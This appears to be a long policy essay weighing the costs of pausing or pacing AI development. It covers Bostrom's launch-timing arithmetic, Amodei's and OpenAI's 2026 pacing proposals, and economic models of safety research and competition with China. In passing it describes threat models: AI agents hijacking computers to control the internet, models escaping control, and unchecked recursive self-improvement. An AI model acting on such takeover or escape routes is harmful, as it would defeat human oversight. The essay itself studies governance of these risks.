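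Anthropic's comparison of Fable with weaker models is the best public evidence that the danger in June was small, though Anthropic also had the most to gain from that conclusion. People who believe the danger is imaginary have reason to want the government to publish at least the yearly figures De Mooy proposes, which would show how many models officials reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. If many models in a row passed a demanding test, officials would struggle to justify a 30-day wait for the next one.

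## Bostrom's calculation of when to launch superintelligence

Most of the harms counted so far are small compared with the harm of delay if AGI is possible and nearly safe. In that case, every month of waiting postpones the medical advances a superintelligence could make, and people who might have lived for centuries die of old age. In 2003, Nick Bostrom concluded that safety matters vastly more than speed, but in 2026 he published a calculation in which speed often matters more. The conclusions differ because the 2003 argument includes everyone who might ever live, while the 2026 calculation includes only people alive today.

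### Everyone who might ever live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began by estimating how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, every second's delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put lowering the risk of extinction ahead of developing technology quickly, although this argument seems to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people could delay technology only by years or decades. If the future would last a billion years, raising the chance of having it by one percentage point would be worth 10 million years of delay. By the same arithmetic, a century's pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction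 by more than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point.

He also noted an exception for people who hold a person-affecting view, which says we have obligations to those who exist or will exist, but no duty to bring extra people into existence. They have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that people alive today will die of old age before technology can save them.

### Forty years against 1,400

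In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of existing people count. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease who will die without the operation, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

In the simplest version, the world either launches superintelligence now or never does. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 percent of such people die each year, and at that constant rate the average person would live another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

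(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, it would hold only for x below 33 percent, because (1 − x) × 60 must exceed 40.

The general formula also allows for a better life after success:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after.

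| Years left after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

These thresholds apply only to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it, and it is more useful to ask how long to wait. According to Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, seem to favour building it eventually.

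### The 170,000 deaths a day

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom cites the figure to show that life without superintelligence is not safe. It equals the number of lives lost to each day of delay only if AGI would soon prevent those deaths.

Even if superintelligence lowered everyone's death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, as Bostrom imagines, about 16,000 people would still die each day. Waiting would therefore account for at most 154,000 of the current daily deaths.

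New treatments would also take time to test, manufacture and deliver to billions of people. Delaying AGI would still do harm despite this lag. If AGI came a year late, the treatments would probably come a year late too, and people who died in the last year of waiting would miss them. But with a long lag, fewer people now alive could benefit. At the model's death rate, only 61 percent would survive a 20-year lag. Bostrom says that medical discoveries by systems just short of AGI would have to go through long clinical trials, yet in his model death rates fall at the moment of launch.

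If superintelligence never cured ageing, most of the 170,000 would die with or without a pause.

### How long to wait

The next version lets safety research lower the risk over time. Waiting makes a launch safer, but people die in the meantime. If p is the risk today and g is the share of it that research removes each year, the best wait in years is:

t = (1/s) × ln[p × (m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)], where s = −ln(1 − g)

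A negative result means that launching at once is best. The table gives some of the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | At once | 14 years |
| 10% | At once | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
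| 50% | At once | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | At once | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 2 months | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

If the risk is 1 percent, launching immediately is best unless research can remove more than about 90 percent of that risk in a year. Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, so a year's delay would deprive that many people of their chance at a very long life, while even perfect research could save only 1 percent.

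Very slow safety progress also favours an early launch. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by a hundredth of its size each year, waiting a year lowers the risk by half a percentage point, but 2.5 percent of the population dies in that time. The best wait is longest when safety progress is slow enough to take years but fast enough to outweigh the deaths. On these assumptions, someone who puts the danger at 80 percent and thinks safety research is useless should want to launch immediately.

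The model's assumed death rate overstates the harm of short delays. It assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, more than three times the actual rate of about 0.75 percent, or 62 million deaths. The model spreads deaths evenly over people's remaining years, whereas most people die old. With the actual rate, a short wait at 1 percent risk becomes worthwhile if research removes about half of the danger a year. If research removes 90 percent a year, the best wait is about six months, compared with none under the assumed rate.

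Even with this correction, the prospect of longer life makes delay harder to justify. A one-year delay must lower the overall chance of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile, whereas a pause that cost $3 trillion needed to lower it by only about 0.09 percentage points.

### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Many people care less about benefits far in the future. Bostrom accounts for this with a discount rate of 3 percent a year, which reduces the value of 1,400 years to about 33 years and the value of 40 years to about 18. He then assumes life after success is twice as good as life now.

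Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. To model this aversion, he raises a person's total discounted, quality-weighted years to the power of 0.74, a typical value in health economics, so that each extra year adds a little less value than the one before.

Adding these assumptions one at a time to the choice between now and never changes the highest acceptable risk as follows:

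| Assumption | 1,400 years left after success | 60 years left after success |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 97% | 33% |
| 3 percent discount rate | 44% | 15% |
| Life after success is also twice as good | 72% | 58% |
| People are also averse to risk | 61% | 47% |

Discounting alone more than halves the headline figure, and it makes some waits much longer. For example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent of its value each year, discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

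The result also depends on Bostrom's assumption of mild risk aversion, which in economists' terms is a coefficient of 0.26. At a coefficient of 1 or more, his formula would make immediate death infinitely bad, so no one would accept any risk of it from an immediate launch. When the risk is 1 percent, none of these adjustments changes the answer much, and the best wait is still zero unless safety progress is extremely fast.

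### A pause once AGI exists

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have AGI, they can study how it behaves and fails, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

In one scenario, AGI is available now, and the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. A pause of 1.3 years would cut a 20 percent risk to about 10.5 percent, and five more years would lower it only to about 8 percent. It is best not to pause if the initial risk is 1 percent, and to pause for about four months if it is 5 percent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent or more.

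If AGI is still five years away and the risk is 20 percent, the best plan would be to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His calculation therefore supports some pauses after AGI is built, but it supports slowing the work before AGI only if the initial risk is very high.

A late pause can still go wrong. The dangers Bostrom lists include a national security exemption that moves AI work into the military, and a temporary pause that becomes permanent. He finds a pause relatively attractive if a leading developer uses up its own lead on safety work, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up, but he puts current leads at only a few months. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), the LessWrong writer wolajacy argues that any pause would probably scare off investors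 and cause an "AI winter" from which progress would be hard to restart. If so, even a short pause could delay medical progress by decades, but nobody has tested this forecast about markets.

### Safety tests

Bostrom's last version assumes that nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and it treats seven levels of risk from 1 to 99 percent as equally likely. Developers test the system each time research has cut its risk by another fifth. The tests are crude enough that a system with a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe passes four times out of five.

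When developers can run tests, it is better to let the results guide when they launch than to fix a date in advance. They launch soon after a run of good results and keep working after bad ones. If AGI is available now and its risk really is 1 percent, they wait 1.4 years on average, although they would launch at once if they knew the risk was that low. If the risk is 99 percent, they wait 8.9 years.

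Testing always helps in the model, but it does not always make a launch safer. In one scenario, it delays the average launch by a year and a half and lowers the average risk from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, the tests clear some systems early, which brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk by 1.5 percentage points.

### Wealth instead of long life

In *The AI Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) considers a similar question: how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. He uses a different model from the one he used for safety spending.

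The acceptable risk from AI depends mainly on how quickly extra income stops making people better off. In the simplest case, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, and AI has a 1 percent chance of ending the world each year. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that people with these preferences would accept a one-in-three chance that everyone dies in exchange for a 50-fold rise in consumption. If people are more risk-averse, the acceptable risk falls to less than 2 percent.

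Suppose that being alive at today's income is worth six units of well-being. If each doubling of income adds the same amount, a 50-fold rise adds nearly four units. With strong risk aversion, even unlimited wealth might add no more than half a unit. Risking six units to gain half a unit makes sense only if the chance of losing them is below about 8 percent, and ordinary growth would provide part of that half unit without the gamble.

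Extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra money does. Someone too rich to have much use for a tenth house may still badly want another decade of life. Bostrom points out that the acceptable risk in Jones's work rises greatly once AI also lowers death rates. The case for accepting a high risk of extinction therefore depends far more on AI's medical benefits than on the wealth it creates.

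### People who do not yet exist

The most serious objection to the 2026 calculation is that it leaves out future generations. If humanity would otherwise continue at its present size for a million years, future people would live a million years in total for each person alive today. If those years count in full, the highest acceptable risk when choosing between launching now and never launching falls from 97 percent to 0.14 percent. If they count a hundredth as much as the years of people now alive, it falls to about 12 percent.

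This arithmetic somewhat understates the case for an early launch, because a war or an engineered disease that a superintelligence might have prevented could end humanity before a later launch. But it shows that the 97 percent figure holds only for someone almost completely indifferent to whether humanity continues.

Bostrom replied to critics online that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete account of ethics, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful for philosophers to work out what each part implies. He also noted that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. That is true, but a voter can care much less about future people than about present ones and still be horrified by extinction, and giving future people one hundredth of the weight of present people is enough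 to change the calculation's answer.

### Many deaths for a few long lives

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. One critic imagined a superintelligence that would certainly kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years per person, two more than people have left now. Under the simple model, this launch is therefore worthwhile, though most people would find it monstrous. The critic added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 97 percent chance of extinction is worse still, because the survivors of the imagined launch could rebuild.

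Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. The model doesn't account for how years of life are distributed, and his later versions address some of what it leaves out. He also thought that killing people by lottery might differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers were the same.

The first reply is fair, but even in the later versions, the best time to launch can come when the odds are still terrible. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent of its current value each year, the best time to launch in the version without discounting is after about nine years, when the chance of killing everyone is still 32 percent. The second reply is weaker, because a company that releases a system it believes has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing technology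 to advance.

### Consent

Unlike heart surgery, which a patient can refuse, launching superintelligence would affect more than 8 billion people at once, including everyone who had said no to it.

Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people generally gain more from an early launch than young and comfortable people. Someone with a 10 percent chance of dying this year should want a year's delay only if it lowers the risk from AI by nearly 10 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying is 0.07 percent, should want the delay for almost any reduction in that risk. An average over the whole population doesn't show these differences. Bostrom adds that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, the best launch date is earlier.

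People also care about things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as whether their children outlive them. Bostrom replies that concern for grandchildren favours waiting while concern for ageing parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out.

Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over to show that old people value staying alive. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. But the people who made decisions for them underestimated the patients' reluctance to give up time. Anyone calculating how much risk all of humanity should take could misjudge people's preferences in the same way.

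The need for consent does not automatically favour delay, because a dying patient who wants to take the risk has not consented to a ban either. But the objection is a good reason for the public, rather than a few companies, to decide.

### What success and failure would bring

In late November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reported Bostrom's estimate that people could live 1,200 to 1,400 years. He stressed that the estimate was hypothetical, that it assumed medicine could eliminate deaths from ageing, and that there was no clinical evidence for it.

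People might also live much longer without superintelligence. If death rates fell to the level of healthy 20-year-olds before a launch, far fewer people would die while developers waited. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years when AGI is available and the initial risk is 50 percent. Bostrom adds that it might make sense to put off AGI for 50 years if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 percent within five years.

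A critic complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely a breakthrough in longevity medicine is. Bostrom replied that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, but that progress had been slow so far and civilisation might collapse in the meantime. He also suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which would be another reason to pause late rather than early. The criticism still holds, because most of his tables assume that death rates will not improve without AGI.

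The model also treats every failure as a quick death. Some critics fear outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If failure could be that bad, the acceptable risk would be lower. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, which would raise the acceptable risk.

### Whether a missed cure is a harm

Online readers of the paper also argued about whether a pause would harm the people who died waiting for a cure. One said that anyone who stopped the development of a drug that would have saved him from cancer would have harmed him, whatever they called it. Another answered that a patient can sue the factory whose pollution caused the cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before they would have found the cure. On this view, the disease causes the patient's death and the pause only fails to prevent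 it.

The first reader replied that a government that forbids research is more like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating than like the retired scientist. This is a good reply to the claim that a pause is mere inaction. But the reader assumed that the operation endangers only the patient, and stopping a surgeon is easier to defend if the operation might kill everyone in the hospital.

The distinction matters most when the gains are modest. Suppose a year of life that AI takes away counts ten times as much as a year that AI adds. If success means living 1,400 years, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 77 percent. If success adds only 20 years, it falls from 33 to about 5 percent. Someone who thinks that causing death is much worse than failing to prevent it can therefore reject most of these gambles unless the medical gains are enormous.

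The people who die lose just as much whichever term is used. A government considering a pause should count their deaths against pausing, as Bostrom does, even if it would not be to blame for them.

### If AGI is impossible

If nobody can build AGI, Bostrom's comparison of 40 years with 1,400 does not apply. The only harm from slowing AI is then the delay to medical advances from less capable systems. If those systems could eventually prevent 1 percent of all deaths, delaying all of them by a year would lead to about 620,000 additional deaths. The figure would be about 56 million if a safe superintelligence could lower death rates as far as Bostrom assumes.

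The smaller figure is still a serious cost, though a halt on only the largest training runs might avoid much of it.

Someone who gives safe AGI a 5 percent chance can count 5 percent of the larger figure, or about 2.8 million deaths for each year of delay.

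## The 2026 proposals to pace AI development

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Their request differed from the 2023 call for a pause. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes pacing as choosing how fast AI development proceeds, and slowing it when more speed would overwhelm institutions. He also complains that nobody has worked out what this would mean in practice. By the end of November, several proposals were specific enough that people could estimate how long each would delay AI.

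### Amodei's plan

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his plan in September and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the work of building its own successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had persuaded him that more capable agents could do catastrophic damage even if they behaved no worse than those in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of such agents might control the whole internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers.

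The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They check its safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so it needs government support.
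3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the danger. The value of his plan depends on how much danger a year of such work removes, which nobody has measured.

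*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. Amodei still rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve its future models. Customers could use the new model during that time.

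Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, after a dip the week before. Investors evidently did not expect the commitments to cost much.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they obey that law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice badly inadequate for superintelligence.

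### Other designs

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had listed four options in August. As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe them, the government could:

- stop companies from improving their most capable models for a time, perhaps by making them spend all their computing power on serving customers;
- require them to devote at least 70 percent of it to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research that they publish;
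- let them use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research; or
- cap the danger each company may create, for example at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month, with outside assessors judging the risk.

In November the group settled on a version of the second option. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, that auditors check the figures, and that the government limit the share used to make AI more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", meaning very rapid self-improvement, by a year.

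The group has doubts about relying on risk assessments for now. A system of safety cases requires a company to convince outside auditors that a model will neither cause harm nor escape control, and to stop development if it can't. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this approach to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. He objects that nobody knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and that auditors under commercial pressure might approve dangerous models anyway.

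OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's sequel. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want the labs to agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could pass a limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

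OpenAI's idea has some appeal for people who think AGI is impossible, because a limit set above human ability would never restrict AI that stayed below that level. But this only works if the measure tracks general ability. A model might predict text very well and still do office work poorly, in which case a limit based on perplexity would hold back a system nowhere near AGI.

### How long the proposals would delay AI

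In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effects of Amodei's measures using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The table adds two figures based on Bostrom's assumption that a safe superintelligence would prevent most deaths. A year's delay would then lead to about 56 million deaths, and it would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile.

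| Measure | Estimated delay | Deaths from the delay if AGI is safe | Cut in the risk needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in training one model | 2–3 days | 0.3–0.5 million | About 0.005 points |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 4 weeks | 4 million | 0.05 points |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | 16–23 million | 0.2–0.3 points |
| 15 percent cap on capability research | 1 year | 56 million | 0.7 points |

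The middle rows show delays to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The death estimates are close to an upper limit because they assume superintelligence follows on schedule and its treatments reach everyone at once.

Lifland thinks even the longer wait is too short. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if the talks failed.

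### Responses from industry, Washington and Beijing

In September, Altman and Elon Musk joined Amodei in calling for pacing (Parrack 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*). Support for the general idea has not led to agreement on a law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly.

The White House has been inconsistent on AI regulation. Amodei says that its Accord on Super Intelligence recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators, and he welcomes a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Reuters reported that President Trump said in early November, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that later that month he told foreign leaders, "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

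The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but it makes China less likely to refuse outright to discuss the subject.

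### Li Gan's estimate of the cost

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled what customers would give up for slower and safer AI development. The model covers one dangerous period, which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI beats top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The lab in the model uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research, and its total computing power doubles every six months.

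The danger at any moment is:

hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly danger of running the current model, k is the danger of each step to a stronger one, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. A slower pace spreads the same steps over more months, so the steps add the same danger overall, but running the models adds danger for longer. Slowing down therefore reduces the total danger mainly by giving safety knowledge time to grow.

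A regulator in the model promises that the combined hazard from three leading companies will never exceed about 5 percent a month and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. It makes the second promise because a rival country might otherwise take the lead.

It may be impossible to keep both the hazard and the length of the run within their limits. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard of running the final model would be 57 times the limit, so research has to halve it almost six times. Even with all the lab's computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months for all of them, and the whole run can last at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no rule can satisfy both limits.

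In Gan's solution, the lab does only safety research for a year, then follows its original path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the path takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research. Customers get nothing until month 30. If safety research is more productive, a milder plan is enough.

| | Full speed | Plan that works even if safety research is weak | Cheapest plan of this kind if safety research is as productive as assumed |
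|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of safety research | As assumed | 69% of that | As assumed |
| Time spent only on safety research | None | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| Customers' share of computing power in the rest of the run | 45% | None | 39% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 8% | 8% |
| Value of services lost over five years | None | 13% | 4.1% |
| Value of services lost over two years | None | All of it | About half |

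### Whose 75 percent?

The 75 percent figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and, as Gan makes clear, is a judgment. The expert estimates compared earlier are all much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent.

The assumed productivity of safety research comes from the same source. The AI Futures Project guessed that strict outside risk assessments would lower the danger from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treated those assessments as equivalent to a year's pause and calculated how productive research would have to be to achieve that reduction. The estimates of the danger and of how much research would reduce it therefore both depend on one group's opinion, and members of that group favour a pause.

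If full speed carried only a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the plan would cut it to about 0.3 percent, and customers would still lose 13 percent of the value of AI services. Gan does not put a dollar value on that loss. If five years of AI services are worth $30 trillion, about a year of American output, the loss is $3.9 trillion. With a catastrophe valued at $3.4 quadrillion, the plan must lower the overall risk by about 0.11 percentage points to offset the customers' loss.

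For someone who puts the risk at 5 percent, the reduction is 4.7 percentage points, far more than enough to justify the delay. For someone who starts from the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 percent, it is about 0.36 points. That is three times the reduction needed to make up for the lost services, but less than the 0.7 points needed if a year's delay also holds up a cure for ageing. For people with moderately low estimates of the risk, the decision therefore depends more on how much AI would do for medicine than on what customers lose.

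### If the danger is not real

The original argument is strongest numerically in the safe-AGI world, where the same plan has no risk to reduce. Customers still lose 4.1 or 13 percent, and every later medical advance may come up to a year late.

The estimated 13 percent loss may be too low. In the model, computing power doubles every six months and grows about a thousandfold in five years, so most of the five-year value comes near the end, after the restrictions are over. If computing power stopped growing in month 30, the loss from the same plan would be about 29 percent.

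The loss also depends on where the computing power goes. Larsen and Dean illustrate their proposal with a company that raises the share of its computing power used to serve customers from 19 to 51 percent, mostly by cutting capability research. Gan assumes that the value of services rises with the square root of the computing power behind them. By that formula, customers would immediately get about 64 percent more value from existing models, though better models would arrive later.

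If AGI is impossible and progress is about to stall, this could be worthwhile, because the company would otherwise have put the computing power into improvements that never came. Using the same computing power for safety research would give customers no such benefit.

A company can also do more safety research without delaying any new capability. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers taking the extra computing power from customers alone, with most of the effort early in the run. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. This reduces the risk much less than the full plan does, but it avoids the main drawback for someone who mainly fears postponing a cure.

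### The value of finding out

The analysis so far assumes that the regulator must choose a plan and stick to it. In practice, people may learn during a delay whether the danger is real. The delay then has option value because the regulator can use what was learned to change the plan, as storing the swine flu vaccine would have allowed.

Suppose a successful launch is worth 10, a disaster costs 100, and never launching is worth nothing. Waiting one period reveals whether the system is dangerous, but cuts the value of success to 9. Let q be the chance that it is dangerous. Launching now has an expected value of:

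10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q

Those who wait launch only if the system proves safe, so waiting is worth:

9(1 − q) = 9 − 9q

Waiting is better when 9 − 9q exceeds 10 − 110q, which happens when q is above 1/101, or about 1 percent.

| Chance of danger | Launch now | Wait and learn the truth | Wait, learn nothing and launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 1% | 8.9 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
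| 20% | −12 | 7.2 | −12.8 |

At 5 percent, launching now has a positive expected value, so a developer who compared it only with never launching would go ahead, but waiting is worth nearly twice as much. At 20 percent, a developer who could learn nothing more should give up the technology, but one who can wait for an answer still expects to gain 7.2. A delay that produces knowledge can therefore make a technology worth pursuing when it would otherwise look too dangerous to use.

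The last column shows the case where waiting reveals nothing and the launch goes ahead anyway, which is worse than launching immediately at every probability of danger. In an intermediate case, where waiting identifies only half of dangerous systems and never misidentifies a safe one as dangerous, waiting is better than launching immediately when q is above about 2 percent.

A delay that produces no knowledge can do more harm than in the example. In Gan's model, when safety research produces no knowledge, the minimum shares for customers and safety research raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a long lag on the models used for research raises it by 16.8 points.

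### Learning by waiting and learning by deployment

People can learn what a technology does by using it as well as by waiting. A city that lets a hundred robotaxis onto its streets, for example, learns by using them. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study both kinds of learning together. Expanding a technology reveals its effects but may be impossible to undo, while holding it at its present scale gives people time to notice problems but postpones the gains.

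In their model, a company decides how quickly to expand, and its interests differ from society's. It may bear less of the harm than other people do, or receive more than its share of the gains. It also knows at least as much as the regulator, who cannot be sure what the company has learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo, economists at MIT, prove two results about an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may expand in each period and changes as evidence comes in:

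- It gives the best guaranteed outcome in the worst case, across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences it might have within the model.
- If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, it is the only policy with that guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

The regulator sets the cap at the level of expansion it would choose itself, given the public evidence. A company that stands to gain from expansion will usually go right up to the cap. If it holds back, it does so to keep the option of stopping if bad news comes, and society benefits from that restraint too.

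This is a good argument for a limit that changes with the evidence over one that lasts a fixed time, such as the six-month pause proposed in 2023, but it does not show how low the limit should be. The model also leaves out foreign rivals and treats any expansion as irreversible, which is more realistic for an AI that copies itself than for a robotaxi that a regulator can take off the road.

If AGI is impossible or misalignment is not a real risk, an adaptive limit does less harm than a fixed one because it loosens when results are good. Amodei would let a qualified agency lengthen the 60- to 90-day wait substantially. Someone who doubts the danger should ask that the agency also be able to shorten it.

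How much researchers can learn by waiting depends on the models they have. Amodei claims that today's systems, unlike those of 2023, are rich material for safety research, which implies that waiting has become more informative. Gan tested whether a lab should pause now or later. If research productivity is constant, a 12-month pause works best at the start and lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early becomes obsolete, the best pause starts in month 9. That delay helps only slightly, since the risk falls to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent if the lab pauses at the start.

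### Losing the lead to China

The most common objection in Washington is that China will not slow down if America does. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those figures, the United States could slow down for Gan's 12 months without falling behind, but not for Amodei's second year.

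Parrack argues that the lead in research matters less than the lead in computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American lab could therefore match the Chinese lab's pace with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

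He adds that racing causes delays of its own. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months, so a steadier pace might not be much slower overall. He also argues that a lead is of little use if China can steal the models. Lifland and colleagues similarly argue that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less to copy.

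These arguments are reasonable, but Parrack's depends on the United States keeping its advantage in chips. He considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. A law that slowed research without protecting the supply of chips could give away the lead he relies on. Amodei therefore wants to keep the export controls while seeking cooperation.

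An agreement with China would answer the objection more fully. The AI Futures Project's Plan A describes one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports that the plan's creators think China might accept because its leaders also worry about the speed of change and cannot rule out an existential risk. IFP recommends that the two governments start with joint guidelines and ways to verify compliance. This preparation would not delay any models, so it would do little harm if the danger turned out not to be real.

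The harm from losing the lead depends on whether AGI is possible and whether it is dangerous. If AGI is safe and gives its owner a decisive advantage, handing it to a rival could be the most harmful effect of pacing, and pacing would not have reduced misalignment risk in return. If AGI is impossible, the loss is commercial and probably recoverable. If AGI is dangerous, coming second is bad, but Americans would be in as much danger if Chinese engineers lost control of a superintelligence as if American engineers did.

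### A pause that becomes permanent

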